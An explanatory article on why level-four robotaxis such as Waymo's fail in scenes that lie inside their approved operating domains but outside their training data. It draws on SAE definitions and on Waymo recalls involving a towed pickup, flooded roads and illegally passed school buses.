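# Why level four robotaxis still fail in situations they were not trained on

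## What level four means, and what it means for a situation to lie outside the training data

A robotaxi is a taxi that a computer drives. In the most advanced services, nobody sits behind the wheel ready to take over. Engineers class these services as level four on a scale from zero, where a person does all the driving, to five, where the car can drive itself anywhere a competent person could. A level four car does all the driving and brings itself to safety when something goes wrong, but only in specified places and conditions.

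Several companies carried passengers this way in the United States at the start of December 2026. The largest is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It operates in 15 US cities, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa only in September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Amazon's Zoox charges for driverless rides in Las Vegas, and Tesla offers them in five Texas cities and three in Florida. The newest entrant, Hyundai-controlled Motional, now serves Uber customers in Las Vegas with no safety driver aboard (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2 December 2026).

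According to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest robotaxi operator in China and competes with WeRide, Pony.ai and others. Apollo Go also runs cars abroad. In November 2025, the trade news site Gasgoo published Baidu's announcement that it was expanding a fully driverless fleet in Abu Dhabi.

Waymo says its cars have 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The figure appears in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, an August 2026 New York Times article that Malaysia's The Star reprinted. Any explanation of the cars' failures also has to account for this record. The cars handle ordinary traffic well but fail in particular situations.

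### What the standard promises

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE International known in the industry as J3016, defines the levels. The automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together drive the car. At level four, the ADS performs the whole driving task, which includes steering, accelerating, braking, monitoring the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. It also performs the fallback, which is the response when the system breaks down or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. Performing the fallback separates level four, where passengers may sleep, from level three, where a person must be ready to take over on request.

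Those conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the places, road types, weather and times in which the company has approved the system to drive. SAE's examples include a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a feature for low-speed freeway traffic in fair weather, on well-marked roads with no construction. The manufacturer sets these limits, and may do so for commercial as well as technical reasons. Severe weather is one such limit for Waymo, which has warned that it could force the company to suspend operations in Denver, according to TechSpot.

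A level five car is not limited to an ODD, but SAE recognizes that a flooded road or a white-out snowstorm might stop it, as it would stop a skilled driver. The car should then pull over and wait.

The boundary of an ODD is less sharp than the examples suggest. SAE does not treat every passing change, such as rain starting or dirt covering the lane markings for a hundred metres, as an exit from the ODD. It leaves the ADS to determine when conditions have changed enough to call for the fallback.

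A successful fallback ends in what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Its form varies with the road and the fault. In *Minimal risk condition*, a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with damage to its forward lidar, the sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, might stop where it is.

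The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to distinguish the minimal risk condition that a given system can reach from the one people should expect it to reach. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, and stopping in the lane is the best anyone could do. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best that this particular system can do, but the system has still failed, because the car can still roll and the shoulder is still there. According to the proposal, level four becomes circular without this distinction, because any system that manages to stop has reached whatever condition it could reach, and nothing separates it from level three. J3016 does permit a stop in the current path of travel, so a robotaxi standing in the middle of a junction with its hazard lights on may have done what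 the standard requires.

A level specifies who is supposed to be driving, not how well the car drives. SAE holds that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns it as a statement of design intent, and a car that performs badly on some road keeps its level.

The fallback has two triggers, a fault in the equipment or software and an exit from the ODD. A strange scene on an approved street, in approved weather, sets off neither if every sensor and processor is working. The software can still request remote assistance, in which staff advise the car from a distance, but only if it detects a difficulty. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicles, says in The Star that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation" and is prone to overconfidence in such situations.

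### From sensors to steering

A robotaxi turns sensor data into driving decisions in a series of processing steps. The raw data comes from cameras, lidar and radar, although some companies, including Tesla, rely mainly on cameras. Many robotaxis also carry a detailed map, surveyed in advance, of lanes, kerbs, signals and speed limits.

Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects with positions, sizes, speeds and labels such as cyclist, cone or red light. Prediction forecasts what other road users will do over the next several seconds, usually as a few possible paths, each with a probability. The planner chooses the car's own path and speed. In a common design, it generates many candidate paths, scores each one for collision risk, traffic law, comfort and progress towards the destination, and passes the best to a controller that operates the steering and brakes. The list of driving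 subtasks in J3016 includes much of this work but has no separate entry for forecasting.

Perception depends almost entirely on machine learning. People label the objects in recorded sensor data, and training adjusts a neural network's parameters until its output matches the labels. Prediction also depends on machine learning, but it needs less hand labelling because recordings already show what each road user did next. Planners have traditionally combined learned parts with rules and scores that engineers write, such as a minimum gap to a pedestrian.

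An end-to-end model replaces the chain of modules, or most of it, with one network that engineers train as a whole, from sensor data to the path the car should take. Information that a list of objects would leave out, such as the direction of a pedestrian's glance, can then still affect the final decision. But engineers can no longer check the values passed between modules to find which step went wrong. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman speculates about another drawback. End-to-end training seems to produce sophisticated behaviour with less engineering effort at the start, but once a system has learned a bad behaviour, finding the data that will remove it can take a lot of work.

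Many designs fall between the two. They use a jointly trained network that still produces objects and forecasts as intermediate outputs, and they apply hand-written checks to the final path. Operators publish little about what design they use, which limits how precisely outsiders can trace a failure to its source.

### Training data and its gaps

The learned parts of the chain are trained on examples, which may come from test drives, cars in service or simulation. The training distribution is the range of situations in those examples and how often each one occurs.

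The frequencies matter because training works on an average. Let *p(s)* be the share of training examples that contain a kind of situation *s*, and let *e(s)* be the model's error on that kind. Training then reduces

*average error = Σ p(s) × e(s)*

where the sum runs over all kinds of situation. Suppose that one example in a million contains a horse loose on the road, and that the model gets every such example entirely wrong, for an error of 1. The average rises by one millionth. Almost no pressure acts to correct the mistake, and a model can score superbly overall while being useless around horses. Where *p(s)* is zero the situation adds nothing to the sum, and the model's behaviour there is a by-product of training on other things.

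A situation is out of distribution, or OOD, when it is missing from the training distribution or so rare there that nobody can rely on the learned behaviour. The threshold depends on the model and on how closely the neighbouring examples resemble the new scene. Engineers choose the training examples, so they can also change *p(s)*. Once they know that a rare scene matters, they can collect or simulate enough examples to make it far more common in training than on the road.

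A situation can also be common on the street but under-represented in the training data. Koopman calls any under-represented situation an edge case, whereas the industry uses the term for rare or unusual situations. High-visibility vests are an everyday sight, but they are an edge case for a system whose training drives avoided construction zones. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction. Matthew Raifman, who leads research on autonomous vehicle policy at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar point in The Star about the crowds at a marathon or festival, which may be an edge case for the cars but are part of a normal weekend in a big city.

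A car may still handle an OOD situation, because the term describes only how the situation relates to the training data. Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, says in The Star that software developed in one place increasingly works in the next without retraining. He adds that the company aims to handle edge cases whether or not its cars have met them before. His claim about new cities is plausible, since a street in Tampa resembles streets in Phoenix in most of the ways that matter to a driver. The danger is in scenes that look like familiar ones but require a different response.

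Koopman illustrates this with a chart that has one cluster of dots for driving data from dry days and another for wet days. The system should handle a new dot that lands inside either cluster. His point A lies between them and might be a road that is still damp after rain. Without examples of damp roads, the system may treat the road as fully dry or fully wet, and the choice is arbitrary. His point B lies far from both clusters and might be a frozen or flooded road, where the training data gives no basis for a response. Damp roads may need only their own cluster of data, which a company can collect once somebody thinks of it, but a flood needs data about a situation unlike any in the existing examples.

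Koopman acknowledges that a driving scene has many more axes than the two on the chart. The extra axes allow a harder kind of novelty, in which every element is ordinary but the combination is new. His example is a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any adequate training set will contain. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and drive on. If the pole is loose and the person is holding it up, they are probably a construction worker, and the car should stop and wait until they turn the sign to "slow".

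The two scenes look nearly alike but call for very different driving. Other clues help, but none is conclusive. The worker should be wearing a high-visibility vest but may not be. The construction zone may be out of sight around a corner. A map of permanent stop signs would help where one exists and is up to date.

In the formula above, the person, the pole and the sign each have a large share of the training examples, but a particular arrangement of them may have a share of zero. Arrangements multiply quickly, and twenty yes-or-no features already allow just over a million combinations. New arrangements are also hard to detect with an alarm for unfamiliar objects, because perception can label every object in the scene correctly and with high confidence. These combinations add to what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to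 matter.

### Inside the ODD, outside the data

A company writes its ODD as a list of conditions, such as permitted streets, road types, hours and amounts of rain, and any scene that meets those conditions is inside it. The training distribution is how often different situations appear across millions of recorded and simulated moments, and it has no definite boundary. A scene can therefore be inside the ODD even if scenes like it are rare or missing in the training data. For example, a clear afternoon on a permitted street satisfies the ODD whether the street holds a row of parked cars or a loose horse. A company could exclude horses, ladders and parade floats by name, but it couldn't complete the list without anticipating everything unusual that a car might encounter.

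Conversely, a condition can be within the training distribution but outside the ODD. For example, a company may gather plenty of data on snow with safety drivers aboard but keep snow out of its driverless ODD until it is satisfied with the results.

Failures outside the ODD need different repairs from failures inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. In the first kind, for example, a car keeps driving in fog thicker than the operator permits. The fault lies in detecting the ODD's boundary or in the fallback, and the operator can improve the weather check or withdraw the cars earlier. In the second kind, the situation meets every written condition of the ODD, but a learned component gives a wrong answer because its training examples did not cover the scene. Better data may help there.

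A car can also fail in a familiar scene because its planner gives too much weight to a goal other than safety, such as keeping up with traffic or finishing the trip. For example, a car might detect a delivery van's door opening and correctly predict that the driver will step out, but squeeze past anyway because stopping would hold up the vehicles behind. Training on more recordings of van doors would do little to fix this, because perception and prediction were already right. Engineers would have to change how the planner weighs its goals or write a rule.

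Real cases do not always fit a single category. For example, a planner that learned from examples how to weigh two goals may weigh them wrongly because the goals rarely conflicted in those examples. It helps to trace the system's processing from the sensors onward and find the earliest step whose output was wrong.

### The towed pickup in Phoenix, December 2023

An old Waymo recall is small enough to follow in this way. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually a change to software or operations, often made before the report is filed, and the result is a software recall. Waymo submitted its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) that February, after it had replaced the faulty software. The report covers 444 vehicles with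 the company's fifth-generation system.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was improperly driving straight along the shared center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. Because the pickup's trailing wheels were turned to one side, it travelled at a constant angle, partly in the turn lane and partly in the ordinary lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind it in that lane and struck it with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, and neither Waymo car was carrying passengers, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

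Waymo attributed the error to prediction, saying its software "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". Neither of the company's two accounts points to the sensors or to perception. Waymo did not publish the mistaken forecast, but the geometry suggests that the software may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the tow truck, as towed vehicles normally do. That would have moved the pickup out of the Waymo car's lane within moments, so the planner's decision not to brake would have been sensible given the forecast. Neither trigger for the fallback applied, since the cars were on ordinary city streets where Waymo ran its service and the company reported no equipment fault.

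The second collision is more instructive because it shows that the first did not change the second car's forecast a few minutes later. Both cars ran the same software, so the same geometry produced the same error, and only an update could change that. Waymo began installing one on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January. The company wrote that it had rigorously tested and validated the fix, but it did not explain what the update changed or whether the change extends to other vehicles that travel out of line, such as a jackknifed trailer.

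The case looks like a failure inside the ODD but outside the training distribution, involving an unusual combination of familiar things. Tow trucks, pickups and turn lanes are all common in Phoenix, but Waymo called an encounter with this arrangement of them exceptionally rare. This diagnosis is an inference, because the recall form lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for not reported. The same two collisions could have happened without any gap in the training data if an engineer had hand-coded a rule that towed vehicles follow their trucks.

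In almost every public case, outsiders can't check whether a scene was outside the training data. Operators keep that data private, and recall reports describe the faulty behaviour but not how many relevant training examples the system had. Anyone outside the company who calls a scene out-of-distribution (OOD) is inferring it from how rare the scene seems, what kind of error the vehicle made and what the company changed afterwards.

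Koopman argues more simply that, unless the equipment was defective, an autonomous vehicle that makes a mistake has "by definition" met something it was under-trained on. He expects objections, but thinks they are really about whether the training can be improved. This is a useful attitude for engineering, because companies can't excuse a mistake by saying the scene was too odd to count. But it is a weak explanation, because if every mistake proves under-training, no mistake could count against the idea. The definition would also classify the hand-written assumption about tow trucks, and the planner that squeezes past the van door, as under-training.

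The claim can be tested if there is evidence for it besides the mistake itself. For example, the same software might handle the common version of a scene but fail when one detail changes, or failures might become less frequent after engineers add examples. Evidence could also come from an experiment in which researchers know exactly what the training set contained. If a system kept failing at a scene after ample training on it, that would be evidence of some other fault. Koopman reports that retraining does not always fix an edge case, and that nobody has yet established why.

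## The flooded road in San Antonio: a hazard detected but not avoided

On the night of 20 April 2026, a Waymo car in San Antonio drove onto a flooded road even though its software had detected the hazard. This differed from the Phoenix failure, in which the software wrongly predicted what another vehicle would do.

During heavy rain, the empty car entered a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, and the water swept it into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo took most of that Friday to retrieve the car, according to *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*, which Government Technology reprinted from the San Antonio Express-News.

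Waymo described the event in two sentences of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect form it submitted in early May. When the car came to an impassable flooded section of road, it "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The defect, according to Waymo, is that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, which were all the Waymo vehicles that could drive without a person aboard. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, and it left the form's space for the cause blank.

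The road was probably inside the ODD that night, because Waymo's first fix was to exclude conditions like these. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, and the airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain. Another Waymo had been caught in high water in San Antonio about two weeks earlier, and Government Technology also mentions earlier floods in Phoenix that left cars stuck with passengers aboard.

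Waymo therefore had some experience of floods, though its training data may have held very few examples of deep water across a fast road. Koopman's chart put a flooded road far from any cluster of data, where the system has no basis for a response. The San Antonio case fits that description only partly, because the software flagged the water as possibly impassable but lacked a sufficient basis, or the right instructions, to stop.

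### From detection to decision

A car can detect water on the road without being able to tell how deep it is. Cameras record light from the water's surface, but little or none from the road beneath if the water is muddy or the night is dark. Lidar pulses mostly reflect off the surface or fade in the water. Waymo's software has trouble detecting the water's depth, according to *Waymo's self-driving cars are getting stuck in floods* (2026), a report from the news agency dpa published in The Star.

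A surveyed map could, in principle, help the car estimate the water's depth. If the map records the height of the road and the car can locate the water's edge, the depth at any point is the height of the water's edge minus the height of the road at that point. This assumes that the water is level and the road is undamaged, and neither may be true in a flood. Depth is also only part of the danger, since a current can push a car sideways in water it could cross if it were still.

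Ordinary driving data also favours driving on through water. Most wet roads are passable, so recordings will contain many puddles for each deep flood, and the right response to nearly all of those puddles was to slow down a little and continue. Recordings of a car entering deep water are even rarer, because companies have good reason not to drive their test cars into floods. A model trained on such data can learn to recognise water but still estimate poorly how often it is deep.

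Stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared on the wet surface, they need about 32 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 67 metres from 40 mph. In heavy rain at night, they may not see a stationary car from 67 metres away. The trade-off between this risk and the flood hazard may explain why the defect affected only higher-speed roads, although Waymo gave no reason in its filing.

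### How a planner can choose the wrong action

A simple calculation, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, shows how a planner that compares penalties could produce the behaviour in the recall. The planner gives each of several actions one penalty if the water is shallow and another if it is deep, then weights the two by its estimated probability that the water is deep.

| Action | Cost if shallow | Cost if deep | Expected cost at a 0.1% chance of deep water | Expected cost at a 5% chance |
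|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 4 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 53.8 |
| Slow and continue | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| Stop on a fast road | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop on a quiet street | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the water is deep, then

*expected cost of slowing and continuing = (1 − p) × 0.5 + p × 1,000*

Suppose the planner estimates *p* at 0.1%. On a fast road, the expected cost is then 1.5 for slowing and continuing and 2 for stopping, so the car slows and drives on. If water that looks like this is deep one time in twenty, the true expected cost of driving on is about 50. The car should then have stopped, and it didn't because the planner did correct arithmetic with an estimate of *p* that was fifty times too low.

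On a quiet street, stopping has a penalty of only 1, so the same planner with the same bad estimate would stop. One wrong probability can therefore cause a defect that appears only on faster roads. The table also shows that slowing down was a poor compromise, because it reduces the risk of skidding in shallow water but, in this example, does not lower the penalty if the water is deep.

A different mistake could produce the same behaviour. Suppose the planner correctly puts *p* at 5%, but its engineers set the cost of deep water at 20 instead of 1,000, perhaps because an empty car has no passengers who could drown. The cost of driving on is then about 1.5, and the car again enters the water. More flood data would correct a wrong probability, but engineers would have to correct a wrong cost themselves. A hand-written rule to slow down for water on fast roads would also look the same from outside.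 Because the cause was left blank, nobody outside Waymo can tell which of these happened, if any did.

### Keeping the cars away from floods

Waymo first narrowed the ODD without changing how its cars made this decision. On the day of the accident, it used weather rules and map changes to restrict driving by all affected vehicles at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. In San Antonio, Waymo stopped carrying passengers, and the service was still suspended a month later.

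The difference between excluding a situation and learning to handle it can be written as a product:

*chance of driving into deep water = chance of reaching it × chance of continuing once there*

Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude predicted flooding makes a car less likely to reach deep water, while better software would make it less likely to continue once it gets there. A company can impose the exclusion within hours, whereas new driving software needs development and testing. But the exclusion doesn't help when a car meets a flood that nobody predicted, because the car responds just as it would have before. Riders also lose service, and the fleet is kept away from scenes that engineers need to record, though test drives with specialists aboard can supply some of them.

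NHTSA did not treat the restrictions as a finished repair. Its 11 May letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), has the heading "Remedy Not Supplied" and requires an amended report describing a remedy.

### Atlanta, one month later

The restrictions did not stop an empty Waymo from entering a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May and staying there for about an hour, as Tolomia reported in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (2026). More than two inches of rain fell on the city during the afternoon rush, according to AJC (2026), the website of the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Waymo said the car reached the water before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood alert, which is one of the signals the company uses to decide when to restrict its cars.

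A separate AJC (2026) article describes a Waymo ride taken by Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, whose 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car got stuck three times. First it pulled over as a precaution into a flooded church car park, and a Waymo agent had to back it out. Fifteen minutes later, it drove into a flooded street without slowing down and stood there for 5 to 10 minutes before getting out by itself. Finally, it drove into water under a bridge in the right lane, which had more water than the left lane, where other cars were getting through easily. An agent had to reverse it again.

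This is one passenger's account, but it suggests that the recall described only part of the problem. The San Antonio car slowed after detecting the water. Knudsen's car did not slow on the second occasion, so the software may have missed the water or classified it as harmless. Under the bridge, no sensor could measure the water's depth directly. The other cars gave some indication of it, but the Waymo did not appear to use this information. In the car park, the car drove into the hazard while trying to reach a safe place.

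Waymo said that only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and that the storm delayed "a handful" of others. It did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood that wasn't caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. Weather rules would give no warning of such a flood. Within days the company had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). It resumed service in Atlanta the following week.

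Two days after the Atlanta storm, Waymo was still working on software updates for flooded roads (Claims Journal, 2026). It appears not to have publicly announced a final remedy by early December, though it may have amended its filing without attracting coverage. Waymo has filed a software remedy for a different defect, in how its cars handle freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists better recognition of those zones and lower speeds in them. In May, the flood recall still lacked this kind of change to the driving itself.

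### San Francisco, 18 November 2026

Before the recall, Waymo had already suspended service in the Bay Area in December 2025 after a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. The storm of 18 November 2026 tested the approach of suspending service in bad weather after Waymo had worked on flooding for seven more months.

This time, Waymo said it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before stopping them, the local site Focal News reported in *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Waymo notified riders through the app shortly after 11 a.m. that service had paused. The suspension covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay.

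Some Waymos were still on the road when the streets flooded. At about 10:20 a.m., water was spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). The woman who filmed it wrote that the car was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Another Waymo became disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register of robot accidents compiled from press reports.

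A passenger named Edward Frazer posted that he had spent an hour and a half travelling from North Beach to Mission Bay. His car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. He guessed that too many people were calling at once.

Cutting the fleet early presumably reduced the number of stranded cars, but outsiders cannot say by how much without fleet figures. It did not prevent the problem, because a regional forecast cannot show which manhole will overflow, and the cars still on the road had to deal with the water themselves.

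The car on Oak Street made the opposite mistake to the car in San Antonio by stopping at water that other drivers were crossing. That is much safer for a passenger, and on the same morning firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars in floodwater elsewhere in the city. But the stop added to a traffic jam. In the worked example, the only drawback counted for stopping was the risk of a collision. A planner that leaves out the delay to the traffic behind will stop too readily, even with a good estimate of the depth.

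The stop on Oak Street also does not show that Waymo had repaired the recalled defect. The recall concerned higher-speed roads, and the cars may always have stopped for water on city streets.

Waymo withdrew its cars before the rain arrived in the next storm. It suspended its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, citing forecasts of severe storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, thanked the company and, in the same message, advised residents to use that Monday for errands and holiday travel.

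## Stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin: a familiar scene broken by a software change

School buses stop on American streets every weekday in term time, so rarity explains Waymo's failures around them less well than it explains its failures in floods. When children get on or off, the bus driver switches on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign. All 50 states then require other drivers to stop and wait, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped buses more often, and the company traced the change to an update of its own software.

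### From one video in Atlanta to a recall

The first case to attract national attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard came out of a side street, facing the right side of a stopped bus, and stopped. It then turned briefly right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across the front of the bus and drove off past its left side while students were getting off nearby. It passed both the stop arm and the crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children where the bus driver can see them.

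*Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that a local station, WXIA-TV, broadcast a video of the manoeuvre. NHTSA had only this report when it opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The Austin Independent School District has cameras on its buses that record illegal passes, according to Education Week (2026), and by late November it had documented 19 by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year. In one case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to the Reuters report *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, published in Claims Journal (2026).

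The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. In an email headed *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. An official told FOX 7 Austin that Waymo refused the district's request because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

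Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles with the fifth-generation system, all of which already had the new software when Waymo filed.

### How a new forecast moved a stopped car

Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank, as it did in the flood recall, but this time it explained the fault in its description of the defect. Its cars have a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This is useful in ordinary traffic, where a car blocking a bus should move. Waymo says the feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour.

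On 20 August 2025, the company released software that changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With the new software, a car could slow or stop correctly for a school bus, but the new predictions could then cause the ADS to classify the car as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature responded by driving the car forward, past flashing lights and an extended stop arm.

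Waymo has not published the forecasts, but invented numbers can show how a better predictor could have this effect. Suppose the predictor estimates the chance that the driver of a nearby bus wants to move and the car is in the way. If the estimate is above 50%, the planner moves the car.

| Scene | Old estimate | New estimate | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| City bus trying to leave its stop | 65% | 95% | Move |
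| School bus loading children | 40% | 60% | Stay |

The old predictor put the two scenes on opposite sides of the 50% threshold, so the car responded correctly to both. The new one separates them by 35 percentage points instead of 25, but it puts both above the threshold. The car now drives past the school bus, even though the planner has not changed. Raising the threshold to 75% would restore the correct behaviour, but engineers would have to know that 50% no longer worked.

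The planner in this example faces its own distribution shift, even though the streets and buses are the same as before. Its inputs are the predictor's outputs, and its engineers chose the threshold based on the old predictor's outputs.

A test that reports only an average can miss such a fault. Suppose a test has 1,000 recorded scenes, of which 20 show a school bus loading. The old software makes 99 mistakes, including one in the school bus scenes. The new software makes 64, including 15 in the school bus scenes. Total mistakes fall by about a third, while mistakes around school buses rise fifteenfold. Testers would catch the problem if they scored school bus scenes separately, but they can do this only for types of scenes that somebody has thought to list. The timing of the release may also have made the fault harder to find. Schools are closed for much of the summer, so test drives for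 an August release would have met few loading buses. However, Waymo can replay older recordings in simulation, and it has not said how it tested this release.

Waymo first recorded the behaviour on 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident, when its monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October, a safety committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. During those eight weeks, the cars received at least 12 citations for this behaviour.

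Waymo wrote that its corrected software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying put for a school bus with its signals on. It did not mention reversing the change to prediction. Fixing the ranking makes sense, because passing the bus would have been wrong even if the forecast had been right. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the bus won't move until its driver has closed the door and switched off the signals, so the car has no reason to make room for it. The mistaken ranking was probably older than the August release, but the old forecasts had not triggered it.

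### Passes that the filed cause does not explain

Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation does not match the videos. In many of them, the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, and in at least one it stopped only when it was almost past the bus. A feature that restarts waiting cars cannot explain why these cars did not wait. The cars that stopped and then drove on were generally not moving out of the bus's way, either.

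Waymo's filing does not rule out other faults. The company found the August problem while analysing "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that its cars had sometimes passed them before. The November software contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

Waymo gave a different explanation for the Atlanta case that prompted the investigation. It said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that neither the flashing lights nor the stop sign was visible to the car, as TechCrunch reported in *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (2025). Such a perception problem is plausible at the start of the manoeuvre, because the lights and sign face traffic in front of and behind the bus and are edge-on or hidden from the side. But the car then crossed in front of the bus and drove along its left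 side, where both should have come into view.

The dates of the next incidents are not entirely clear. TechCrunch reported that at least five of Austin's 19 passes came after 17 November, when Waymo finished installing the correction. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) put five incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. If some of them happened during the installation, the cars involved may have been running the old version. That cannot explain the passes that the district recorded in January, after the installation was complete.

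### The data collection in Austin

In mid-December, days after the recall, the district held a half-day "data collection" event to help Waymo train its cars. Employees gathered buses and stop-arm signals from across the fleet in a school car park so that Waymo could record them with its own sensors, Wired reported in *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop for School Buses* (2026). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, later told a Senate hearing that the event was meant to gather data on different lighting patterns and conditions, according to The Verge.

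Lighting patterns can be harder for a computer to recognize than for a person. A strobe light may be on for only a small part of each cycle. If it is on for a tenth of the time, a camera with a very short exposure will capture it lit in about one frame in ten, so the software has to combine several frames to tell a flashing lamp from a dead one. Manufacturers also fit different lamps, so a system that has learned one bus's pattern may identify another's with less confidence. More recordings of more buses could help.

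The passes continued after the event. The district reported one on 12 January and had counted 24 by mid-month, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A car drove past a bus on 19 January as children waited to cross, and federal investigators added another pass, on 25 March, to their inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

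### A remote assistant's answer on 12 January 2026

Those investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that determines the causes of accidents but cannot order a recall. The NTSB opened its investigation in January and published preliminary findings on one incident in March, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

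At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo in the left of the two eastbound through lanes was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

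The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

In this case, the software stopped the car and sent an appropriate question to a human agent, who gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake or described what the agent could see. If the agent saw only a still image or a few seconds of poor video, the strobes might have looked dark, although the stop arms should have been visible.

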